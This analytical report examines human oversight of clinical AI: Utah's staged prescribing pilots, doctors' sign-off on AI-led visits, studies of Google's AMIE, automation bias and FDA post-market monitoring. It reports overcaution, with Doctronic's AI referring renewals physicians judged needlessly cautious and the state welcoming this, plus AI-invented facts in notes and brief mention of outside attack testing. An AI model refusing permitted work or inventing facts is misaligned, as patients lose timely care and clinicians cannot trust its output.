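In its FAQ, Utah promises patients that where it permits an AI tool to diagnose them, a licensed clinician "reviews the work before it changes anyone's care."

This is true of Nolla's first stage but not of the later ones. In the second stage, the prescription goes straight to a pharmacist and physicians review cases weekly, so a patient could use the cream for several days before a physician looks at the case. In the third stage, physicians may never look at up to 90 percent of cases.

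According to the next sentence of the FAQ, pilots begin under supervision and move out of it as evidence accumulates, and a later answer describes the stages accurately. A careful reader can work out what happens, but many patients will stop at the first answer, and they want to know whether a doctor has seen their case.

Doctronic's agreement requires the company to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it uses their data and how to complain to the state. The required disclosures do not include whether a physician will review the AI's decision before it takes effect. The app could show this on every prescription, which would cost the company almost nothing and let patients know when the answer had changed.

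### A doctor's name on a prescription no doctor wrote

Every prescription in the pilots carries a licensed physician's name and National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies a US clinician in billing and pharmacy records. According to HealthDay, Wenus acknowledges that Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them.

A doctor's name on the prescription gives the pharmacist an accountable prescriber and the patient a doctor to hold responsible, and it helps the order fit a federal system built around licensed prescribers. But it does not show that the doctor considered the case. In the first stage, two physicians have considered the case, but by the third, most prescriptions may carry the name of a doctor who never looks at them.

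The state says a physician approves each refill either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system." This resembles a clinic's standing order for eye exams, but an assistant following a standing order checks simple criteria such as age and diagnosis. Nolla's app has to interpret a patient's face before it can apply any rule. A doctor can therefore approve in advance which cream suits moderate acne without judging whether a particular patient has it.

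Under the Doctronic agreement, the division will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who does not deal directly with a patient or another provider. Holland & Knight reports that the October agreements also cover certain clinicians affiliated with the companies.

The FAQ tells patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched." This is true in the narrow sense that the standards remain law, although the state declines to enforce them. But a patient would probably take it to mean that the state could discipline the named doctor for a careless prescription. The Doctronic agreement largely rules that out if the doctor did nothing except allow their name to be used.

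Read literally, the condition about contact would also remove this protection from a named prescriber who phones a patient about a doubtful refill. Doctronic can avoid the problem by having other physicians make those calls, but then the doctor named on the label would know less about the patient than they do.

#### Who pays for a mistake

A patient can still sue the company or the doctor for malpractice. Before enrolling anyone, a company must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI-initiated risks or self-insure. Its user terms may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

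Self-insurance protects patients only up to the amount the company can pay. Nolla announced a $4.5 million seed round when it launched in the United States, and one serious judgment could exceed that. Patients can't turn to the state for compensation, since the statute rules out state responsibility and Doctronic agreed to cover claims against the two agencies.

Four months after Doctronic's service opened, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reported that the company's terms still said it could not be liable for malpractice and denied any doctor-patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals made in the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists updated terms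 that clarify liability among the improvements to the pilot.

### Pelvic floor therapy and dental X-rays

Expect Fitness, which joined the program in October, treats women with urinary incontinence, pelvic pain and problems after childbirth. Its software uses a patient's questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes, then drafts a home exercise plan. Licensed physical therapists review the plans in the first phase.

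This pilot may depend even more than Nolla's on what patients report. A physician checking the acne app can look at the photographs, but a therapist checking a plan has mainly the patient's answers. If a physical exam would have pointed to a different problem, the software and the reviewer will probably both miss it.

Dentacor takes mobile dental care to homeless shelters, recovery programs and transitional housing. In its 12-month pilot, a dental hygienist and an AI tool must both confirm a diagnosis from an X-ray, and any disagreement goes to a dentist, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Dentacor*. This is assistive AI, because a clinician also interprets the image. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the pilot tests whether that clinician can be a hygienist instead of a dentist.

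The two-reader rule works best if the hygienist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise, the hygienist may just accept that answer, and the dentist will never hear about the case. Boyd also named pink eye and urinary tract infections as examples of routine problems that AI might diagnose safely.

### What Doctronic's first five months showed

Nolla's pilot is too new to have produced results, so the earliest evidence on staged review comes from Doctronic. Its chatbot renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days from an initial list of about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

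A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that carries pharmacy records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health, and the system either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The original agreement called for physicians to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every decision after the fact, and then 5 to 10 percent of decisions each month. The agreement listed concordance as a measure but, unlike Nolla's, set no pass mark in the review plan.

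In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. It reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that physicians agreed in 97 percent of those, and both figures have been widely repeated. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, that physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. The 97 percent counts every case in which at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate, according to both the Fierce Healthcare article and Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

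Here is what those percentages would mean for 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and the second sided with the AI | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician, who agreed with that | 193 |
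| AI passed the case to a physician, who thought it too cautious | 87 |

Second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first physician had disagreed with the AI, so their review could only raise the agreement rate. If they had also checked the 655 approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

Still, the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that many were matters of judgment. Clinicians also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the state's slides. Agreement between clinicians is a fair standard for a task on which doctors differ, and Utah now expects companies to publish the comparison.

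How agreement is counted could decide whether Nolla passes. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95 percent pass mark on the first physician's judgment alone but meet it once the second physician's was added. Two physicians will also review each of Nolla's early cases. If each agreed with the app 95 percent of the time, independently of the other, both would agree in only about 90 percent of cases, while at least one would agree in nearly all of them. Regulators need to define agreement before they see the results.

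#### Overcaution and the next version

The AI passed 28 percent of requests to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory work, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Physicians thought it was too cautious in 31 percent of those cases. In a passage of the data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state called overcaution welcome in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it.

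Doctronic seems keener to do so. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients a needless appointment, but the 91 percent figure applies to the cautious version. Any cases that a tuned version approves but the old one passed to a physician are likely to be harder, so physicians should again review them in advance before anyone relies on the earlier figure.

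#### Other evidence from the first phase

About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk to patients in the disagreements it had analyzed as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they deliberately attacked the system, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

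Doctronic's own physicians made the judgments behind the agreement rates, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review. More fundamentally, a physician had to authorize every renewal during these months, so the rates measure how often a doctor would have objected, but not what happens to patients when no doctor reviews the renewal first.

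### The licensing board's demand and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) demanded the suspension in an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also rejected the idea that refills are routine paperwork, arguing that each one is a chance to adjust a dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

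The state rejected the board's recommendation the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They said the AI had to ask about side effects, interactions and effectiveness at every renewal. Their main argument was that a physician was approving each renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also complained that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

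The reply deals well with the concern about immediate danger, since doctors still checked everything in the service that a suspension would have stopped. It does much less to answer the board's concern about what comes next. If the pilot is safe because a physician approves every refill, its safety is no argument for removing the physician. The state relies on data from the first phase to make that argument, but those data were still limited.

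The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any later move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe, effective and fair. This seems more useful than demanding immediate suspension, because it lets the pilot collect data and puts the burden of proof on those who want to reduce review.

The board's complaint about being left out was also reasonable, and the state has changed its practice by setting up the joint working group and asking the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting approval.

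### What changed in the Doctronic pilot

Critics also objected that Doctronic could not see a patient's full medical record. Pharmacy data show which drugs a patient has received, but not worsening kidney test results or a diagnosis made last month. The AI office accepted in its May memorandum that this medical history matters most in chronic disease, which is the area Doctronic works in.

Even so, it decided against requiring access to records. By one estimate it cites, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people who would benefit most. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and that the company record the reason if they declined both.

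One part of the office's reasoning is weak, because the drug list evidently included medicines for which a pharmacy record was not enough. The office argued that the list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memorandum it proposed requiring current laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone.

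The state has since removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, from the list. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, can cause dependence. Both had passed the original clinical review, so the later criticism from doctors and pharmacists was useful.

The state also changed the rule for leaving the first phase. According to the FAQ, the whole pilot could previously advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Under the old rule, 250 refills of common blood pressure pills could have allowed the AI to renew blood thinners without prior review. If the groups match the agreement's drug classes, which number at least nine, moving every group past the first phase would take at least 2,250 prescriptions.

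The plan for review in the second phase is less clear. The original agreement required physicians to check every decision afterwards, and the state's April letter also described clinician review soon after each prescription. Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the company would check only 10 percent. The difference matters because the second phase is the first in which a mistake can reach a patient before a doctor sees it.

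Doctronic's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and no decision to extend it appears to be public. According to the FAQ, any continuation requires a new decision. If the term was not extended, the state's promise not to enforce its rules has lapsed and the AI is no longer allowed to authorize refills. The pilot was still in its first phase in August, ten months into the term, so its first year can have produced little if any evidence about prescriptions that take effect before a physician reviews them.

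## Having a doctor sign off after an AI-led visit

Utah's pilots begin with a doctor approving each decision and then loosen the review. At Akido, a Los Angeles company that runs clinics and street medicine teams, a doctor still gives approval but is absent from much of the conversation with the patient. Akido's software, ScopeAI, suggests questions for the patient and drafts the diagnosis, which a doctor then approves, sometimes without having met the patient.

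CalMatters' *Can AI help make homeless Californians healthier?* (2026) describes how doctors sign off on AI-led visits in homeless encampments. An outreach worker with no medical training interviews the patient using ScopeAI on a tablet or laptop. The software transcribes the conversation and suggests new questions based on the answers. When it has enough information, it proposes diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. In a demonstration with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing, it suggested chronic lung disease or bronchitis, a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler. A doctor reviews each case remotely, usually the same day, and approves the prescriptions, changes them or, if the case is complex, arranges to see the patient.

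In Akido's clinics, a medical assistant interviews the patient. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that ScopeAI's draft includes a log of the reasons for each decision, and that one provider can oversee a team of assistants. The doctor may get involved sooner than on the street. Web Summit's *Solving humanity's healthcare crisis means turning to AI* describes a demonstration in which a physician reviews and modifies the plan in real time, and puts the length of a clinic visit at 45 minutes.

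### Patients, accuracy and doctor time

Akido's street teams began using ScopeAI in Los Angeles County in 2023 and had seen more than 5,000 patients with it there by January 2026. The million people Akido (2026) mentioned in a July announcement are those with access to its network, not patients whose visits ScopeAI has guided.

Akido says the correct diagnosis is among ScopeAI's top three suggestions 99 percent of the time. That is a lenient measure, because the doctor still has to choose among the three. And if the "correct" diagnosis is the one a doctor signed after reading ScopeAI's suggestions, the software has influenced the answer it is graded against. In July the company said it had tested ScopeAI on 203,000 patient encounters using its own framework, but gave no accuracy figure from those tests.

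Caseload is the best indicator of how much time doctors spend on each patient. Before ScopeAI, each street medicine doctor in Los Angeles and Kern counties could look after about 200 patients at a time. The number is now closer to 350, which leaves 43 percent less time per patient if the doctor works the same hours. Akido attributes the increase to less routine questioning and paperwork, so the time for clinical judgment may have fallen by less than 43 percent.

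In its July announcement, Akido instead promised patients more time with a doctor. It reported five times as much face-to-face time per visit but didn't specify whether that time is with a doctor or an assistant. The company gave no figures for how long doctors spend on each draft or how often they change one, and it didn't explain what patients are told about the software's part in their diagnosis. It reported that its street patients use emergency departments 55 percent less than national rates, but that comparison can't show how much ScopeAI contributed.

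### Why the diagnosis is legally the doctor's

A licensed doctor decides on the diagnosis and places the orders, so the doctor is the one practicing medicine under state licensing law. Akido therefore doesn't need the kind of waiver that Utah gives Nolla. However, software with a doctor's sign-off can still count as autonomous, at the lowest level, under the American Medical Association's billing terms. Google researchers place their own system at that level.

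Whether doctors check the AI's work also matters under federal device law. A company in Akido's position can claim the FDA's exemption for software that supports a professional's own judgment, but the claim is weaker if doctors sign without checking. UpDoc (2026) instead sought FDA clearance and announced in June that it had received it. Its software uses language models that deal directly with patients and can, for example, adjust a patient's insulin within limits that a physician has approved.

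An AI-led visit becomes nearly autonomous in practice when the doctor has no independent basis for disagreeing. A doctor who reviews a draft knows mainly what the software asked about and what the assistant passed on, so they may miss a hesitation or a strange smell that they could have followed up on if they had taken the history themselves.

Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, told CalMatters about a patient with scabies who had no access to a shower. He would normally treat scabies with a shampoo or body wash, but he prescribed this patient pills instead. The patient needed a second dose a week later, and Feldman had to decide whether to hand it over immediately and risk it being lost or stolen. He doubts that AI would know to ask about the shower, or that a doctor who had never met the patient could make that decision.

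### Testing sign-off with actors

The most detailed test of this arrangement is a simulation using Google's medical chatbot, AMIE. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), actors played patients in 60 scripted cases. AMIE interviewed them by text chat but was not allowed to give them a diagnosis or personal advice, and a second program checked each reply for either. AMIE then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient.

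Twenty experienced primary care doctors reviewed the drafts. They could read the full conversation, edit anything, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The reviewers did not know whether a person or the AI had done each interview.

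| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Independent doctors rated the overall result, after review, as good | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |

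AMIE did better than the human interviewers, but the interviewers had no training in this unusual task, and doctors don't normally hold back their opinions while taking a history. The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13, and made no difference to their quality in the other 43.

AMIE's drafts left reviewers room for improvement, although good drafts leave less to improve and any change to them is more likely to do harm. The correct diagnosis came first in only 49 of the 60 cases. Reviewers approved 56 of the 60 patient messages, but independent doctors judged that they had failed to edit the message appropriately in 26 cases. By that judgment, at least 22 of the approved messages still needed different edits, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that the review worked.

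The reviewers were better at catching invented facts. AMIE's notes contained such errors about as often as the human interviewers' notes contained misremembered details. Reviewers could compare each note with the conversation beside it on the screen, and they consistently corrected these errors. They also often added tests or told patients to seek more urgent care, and the scoring may not have fully captured the value of these changes. Some edits only shortened AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for its diagnosis.

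Reviewing a case took about 60 percent as long as doctors in an earlier study had spent on a full consultation by text. At that rate, a doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients, close to the 1.75-fold increase in Akido's street caseloads. Akido's figure alone therefore doesn't prove that its doctors are rushing, though caseload is only a rough measure of workload.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

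*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about their problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Their clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

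Seven internal medicine physicians took turns supervising, one per conversation. The supervisor watched live through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off, and talked to the patient afterwards. The supervisor had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI caused serious distress, if what it said could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

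The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. In three cases, a supervisor made a remark to the patient: once to check symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. These results are encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. If three in every 100 conversations needed stopping, a study of this size would have about a one in 20 chance of seeing none. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

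Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the charts of the 98 patients who had gone on to see a clinician. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, placed it in the top three in 75 percent and ranked it first in 56 percent. The top-three figure is far below Akido's 99 percent. That gap is a reason to ask how Akido arrived at its number, though it doesn't show that ScopeAI is better, because the two companies tested different patients in different ways.

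Doctors who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated AMIE and the clinicians about the same on diagnosis and the safety of their plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, reading the medical record and, in most cases, seeing AMIE's summary.

The Boston study tested AI preparation for a visit under live physician supervision, rather than sign-off after one. Every patient still had an appointment with a clinician, and the supervision used more doctor time than the AI could have saved. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians completed, they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit, partly because research staff had to email the documents. This problem would be more serious with sign-off alone, because a doctor who doesn't meet the patient can't make up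 for an unread summary by asking questions.

### Do doctors catch the AI's errors?

The usual reason to doubt a doctor's sign-off is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced readers were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure dropped from 80 to 20 percent.

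Those radiologists had the original images. A doctor who reviews an AI-led visit often has less independent evidence, so there is little reason to expect that doctor to be better at rejecting a wrong answer.

In the randomized part of NOHARM, run in 2026, 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine each wrote plans for six written cases based on real requests for specialist advice. They did two cases with ordinary reference sources but no AI, two with access to the chatbot GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored all 606 plans against specialists' ratings of what would help or harm the patient, giving more weight to serious errors.

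Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but lower than leading AI models working alone. They often left out good advice from the chatbot. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either their actual plans or the chatbot's responses to them, evidently because the doctors and the AI had made different mistakes.

The scoring was strict about omissions, and a busy doctor may have good reasons to leave out minor advice. The physicians also had to ask the chatbot for help and write their own plans, and those who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. At Akido, the doctor starts with a complete draft, so good advice stays in unless someone deletes it. That should reduce the omissions seen in NOHARM, but it may worsen automation bias.

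Doctors accepted bad advice from the AI in the mammography experiment and left out its good advice in NOHARM. In the AMIE simulation, they changed good diagnoses more often than they fixed poor ones. In all three, doctors had difficulty telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and requiring a doctor's signature does nothing to solve that problem.

Missing advice is especially hard to notice. A reviewer can question a strange prescription in the draft, but has to think independently to realize that a necessary blood test is missing. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems working alone, omissions made up more than 80 percent of the potentially severe errors.

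A second AI may help with this. In NOHARM, having one model review another's answer often improved the answer if the final reviewer was a strong model. Pairing models from different companies worked better than having a model review its own work. Another option is for the clinician to decide before seeing the AI's opinion and then have AI check the decision, as medical workers did at a Nairobi clinic described in Kim (2026), *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

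### Is the review worth the wait?

The argument for sign-off is that doctors contribute more than a diagnosis. They can correct invented facts, send a patient to the hospital, or replace a plan the patient can't afford or follow. The Boston clinicians did better than the AI on practicality, which suggests that this contribution matters, at least when the doctor has met the patient. Sign-off also leaves a licensed person responsible for the decision and able to call the patient back if something looks wrong.

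Waiting for a doctor's approval delays treatment. A wait until the evening matters little for a stable patient with a phone, but it can matter a great deal for someone in an encampment, whom the team may have to find again. Akido told Fierce Healthcare that eight in ten people it cares for have a substance use disorder, and a patient who is ready to start treatment in the morning may have left by the time a doctor approves it. But mistakes are also more dangerous for these patients, because they may have no easy way to report a bad reaction to a drug. Leah Goodridge, a housing policy expert, and the physician Oni Blackstock have argued that companies should not test AI on homeless or low-income patients at all.

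Akido responds that many of these patients would otherwise see nobody. CalMatters cites a survey in which only 39 percent of homeless Californians had a primary care provider. For those without one, a late review by a remote doctor may well be better than no care. It compares less favorably in an ordinary clinic, where patients might otherwise see a doctor the next week.

Faster review is possible, but it takes more of doctors' time. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A doctor must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. At K Health, a virtual clinic, a chatbot takes the first history, then a clinician reads the transcript and deals with the patient directly. This keeps more of the independent check that is lost when a doctor only signs off.

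A doctor's sign-off may give patients false comfort, which is harder to measure than delay. A patient who hears that "a doctor reviewed your case" may assume that the doctor reached the diagnosis independently. Even if the doctor only spent a minute on a summary, that patient may be less likely to seek a second opinion than one told that software proposed the diagnosis. On current evidence, a clinic can reasonably expect a careful reviewer to catch invented facts and unworkable plans, but it shouldn't count the signature as a second diagnosis.

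### Signs that a review is real

A clinic can estimate the time available for each case from its staffing. If one doctor covers nine assistants who run 45-minute visits back to back, the doctor has at most five minutes per case, even if they see no one in person. With three assistants, the limit is 15 minutes. The reviewers in the AMIE simulation needed more than half as long as a full consultation takes, so a doctor who signs complex cases in a minute or two is probably reading only the summary.

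How often doctors change the drafts is also informative, but only at the extremes. If a doctor changes nothing in hundreds of varied cases, either the drafts are extraordinarily good or the doctor has stopped checking them. Frequent changes don't prove that the review helps, since the AMIE reviewers made many edits that did not improve the diagnosis. A clinic can learn more by asking another doctor to compare each draft with its reviewed version, without knowing which is which. It can also add a few drafts with deliberate errors to the queue, with safeguards that keep them from reaching patients, and count how many the reviewers catch.

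The reviewer also needs the full transcript or recording, the medical record, and a quick way to reach the patient. AMIE's reviewers said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. In Boston, two people had to leave the study because their chat with AMIE turned to pregnancy or mental health, though their charts listed a different reason for the appointment. A clinic should record whether the doctor opened the transcript before signing, and ask doctors to note their own likely diagnosis before seeing the software's list.

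## Checking the system after launch

Once clinicians stop reading each result, a fault is found only if someone reports a harm or notices an odd pattern across many results. Federal rules rely mainly on reports. Each clinic largely decides whether anyone measures how well the cleared eye systems work there.

### What the manufacturer has to report

A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the deadline is five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the information can come from any source, and the company must investigate each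 event and its cause. If a nurse phones to say that the software keeps missing obvious disease, the company must treat the call as a complaint and evaluate it.

Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment or diagnostic facilities have ten working days to report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions. Physicians' offices, where many of the eye exams take place, don't have to report any of these events, though they can do so voluntarily.

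These rules are hard to apply to missed diagnoses. Permanent loss of sight is a serious injury, and a false negative may have contributed to it. But a single miss can look like normal performance, because the products' published accuracy figures allow for some misses. The company's duty also begins only when it hears about the case.

### One report for the eye systems

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year (FDA, *MDR Data Files*). It publishes them in a database called MAUDE, which holds the last ten years of reports and is updated monthly (FDA, *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*). The agency planned to make the data available in a newer system during 2026.

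At the end of May 2026, FDA's *TPLC*, a summary page for each type of device, listed one adverse event report for the autonomous eye systems and no recalls. The page seems to go back only to about 2021. The report dates from 2025 and is coded for raised eye pressure and glaucoma, which could reflect either a reaction to dilating drops or glaucoma that went unnoticed because the software doesn't look for it.

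There has been only one report of any kind nationwide, far fewer than the number of errors to expect. The Boston clinics, all in a single hospital system, have had roughly 2,900 exams that gave a result. If 10 percent of those patients had more-than-mild retinopathy and the software was as accurate as in its trial, it probably missed about 37 of them.

Missed disease can easily go unreported because the patient usually feels well, perhaps for years. When their sight fails, they may have a different doctor, and the specialist who makes the diagnosis may not know that software once cleared them. Nobody then has a reason to call the manufacturer. The FDA warns in *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* that under-reporting makes it impossible to calculate from these reports how often an event happens. The near-empty record is better evidence about immediate harms, such as a bad reaction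 to eye drops, because patients and staff would notice those.

The same problem affects AI devices generally. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found reported adverse events for 5.2 percent of them and recalls for 5.8 percent. Both rates are lower than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) process. AI devices may be safer, but their failures are also harder to notice than a pump breaking. The reporting codes don't help much, as *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes a scheme in which only one of 27 broad categories of device problem covers software. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to adapt its reporting to faults specific to AI, such as a mismatch between a clinic's patients and the data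 used to train the software.

### When the software changes

An update can change the software's accuracy in every clinic that uses it, and it may rest on much less evidence than a new trial would provide. When Digital Diagnostics sought clearance for IDx-DR v2.3 in 2022, it ran the new version on stored data from 850 participants in the original 2017 trial, according to Innolitics. Sensitivity was 87.7 percent and specificity 90.1 percent, nearly the same as before. Reusing the data allows a fair comparison between versions, but it can't show how the new version handles the photographs that clinic staff take today. Eyenuk ran a new study for EyeArt v2.2.0 and measured its accuracy on 336 eyes from 171 people.

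Companies can now get some updates approved in advance by submitting a plan for them, which the FDA reviews along with the product. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks companies to describe the changes they intend to make, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission each time, though other changes can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

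This lets a company fix a known weakness faster, but the FDA approves only the company's method for testing an update and doesn't review the result before the new version reaches patients. A clinic should ask whether its product has such a plan and insist on written notice before each update, so that it can compare its figures before and after. The comparison will catch only large changes. With 200 results before the update, 200 after, and a positive rate of about 17 percent, the rate would have to move by more than seven percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

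### The FDA's plans for monitoring

Accuracy can also change when the software stays the same. The causes Brant and colleagues list are changes in how staff take the pictures, in camera calibration and in the patients. They rechecked Google's eye system in India after it had screened about 600,000 people. US rules don't generally require this kind of recheck for a cleared device.

The FDA has been moving slowly toward asking manufacturers for a plan to monitor performance after launch. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance recommending one, as *From Bench to Bedside* describes, but later put the final version on its lower-priority list. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect a decline. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that companies test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks,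 which can't predict how they will perform in a working clinic.

A discussion paper from August 2026 goes further, but it covers generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, whereas the eye systems only sort photographs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the paper's main ideas. Companies might periodically repeat standard tests, have clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for worsening performance. They might also have to detect changes that another company makes to the underlying language model. In return, the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale.

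That trade would suit products like Utah's prescribing apps, but it works only if the later checks happen. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that current quality rules require new testing when a company changes its design, but a generative system may drift without any such change. She adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers and that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to make this kind of trade. The agency may be less reluctant now, since its TEMPO pilot already lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization, according to MedTech Dive. The discussion paper, which drew more than 500 comments according to RAPS's *GenAI*, is not policy.

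The most concrete step is an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in US hospitals, which ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced on December 3, 2026 (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will analyze 12 months of data, publish the results on a web dashboard, and test some devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals through March 2027, so if the 12 months begin after that, full results won't be available before spring 2028. The project may also miss small practices and health centers that use the eye exam but aren't affiliated with a hospital.

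### What a clinic can measure itself

A clinic can learn a good deal from four figures.

| Measure | What a change may point to | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ungradable exams, by operator, camera and age group | A dirty lens, a new operator, more patients with cataracts | The software's log |
| Share of positive results, by site and camera | Different patients, worse pictures, a software update | The software's log |
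| Specialists' findings on referred patients | More or fewer false alarms | Eye doctors' reports |
| Overreads of randomly chosen negative results | Missed disease that is visible in the photographs | An eye specialist whom the clinic pays |

The first two need no eye expert, so clinics have little reason not to track them every month. The ungradable share is the most useful early warning because staff can often fix the cause.

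Positive rates are harder to interpret, since no single rate is normal. Boston's was 18 percent, while nearly a quarter of patients tested positive at OSF HealthCare, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*. Comparing each site with its own past results and with similar sites is more useful, but chance alone causes wide swings. If the true rate is 17 percent, a site with 200 results will usually have a rate between 12 and 22 percent, and one with 50 results between 7 and 27 percent. A busy site is worth investigating if its rate stays well below the 9 percent or so that false alarms alone should produce.

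Someone also has to act on the figures. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advises buyers to decide in advance how they would notice that a device is failing and who has the authority to switch it off. For an eye exam, a simple written rule could be that a site stops using the device if its share of ungradable exams doubles, and refers patients to an eye doctor until someone finds the cause.

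### Why referrals don't reveal missed disease

A clinic can use specialists' reports to work out what share of its referrals were false alarms, at least among patients who attend the specialist appointment. The reports don't cover patients whom the software wrongly cleared, because nobody referred them.

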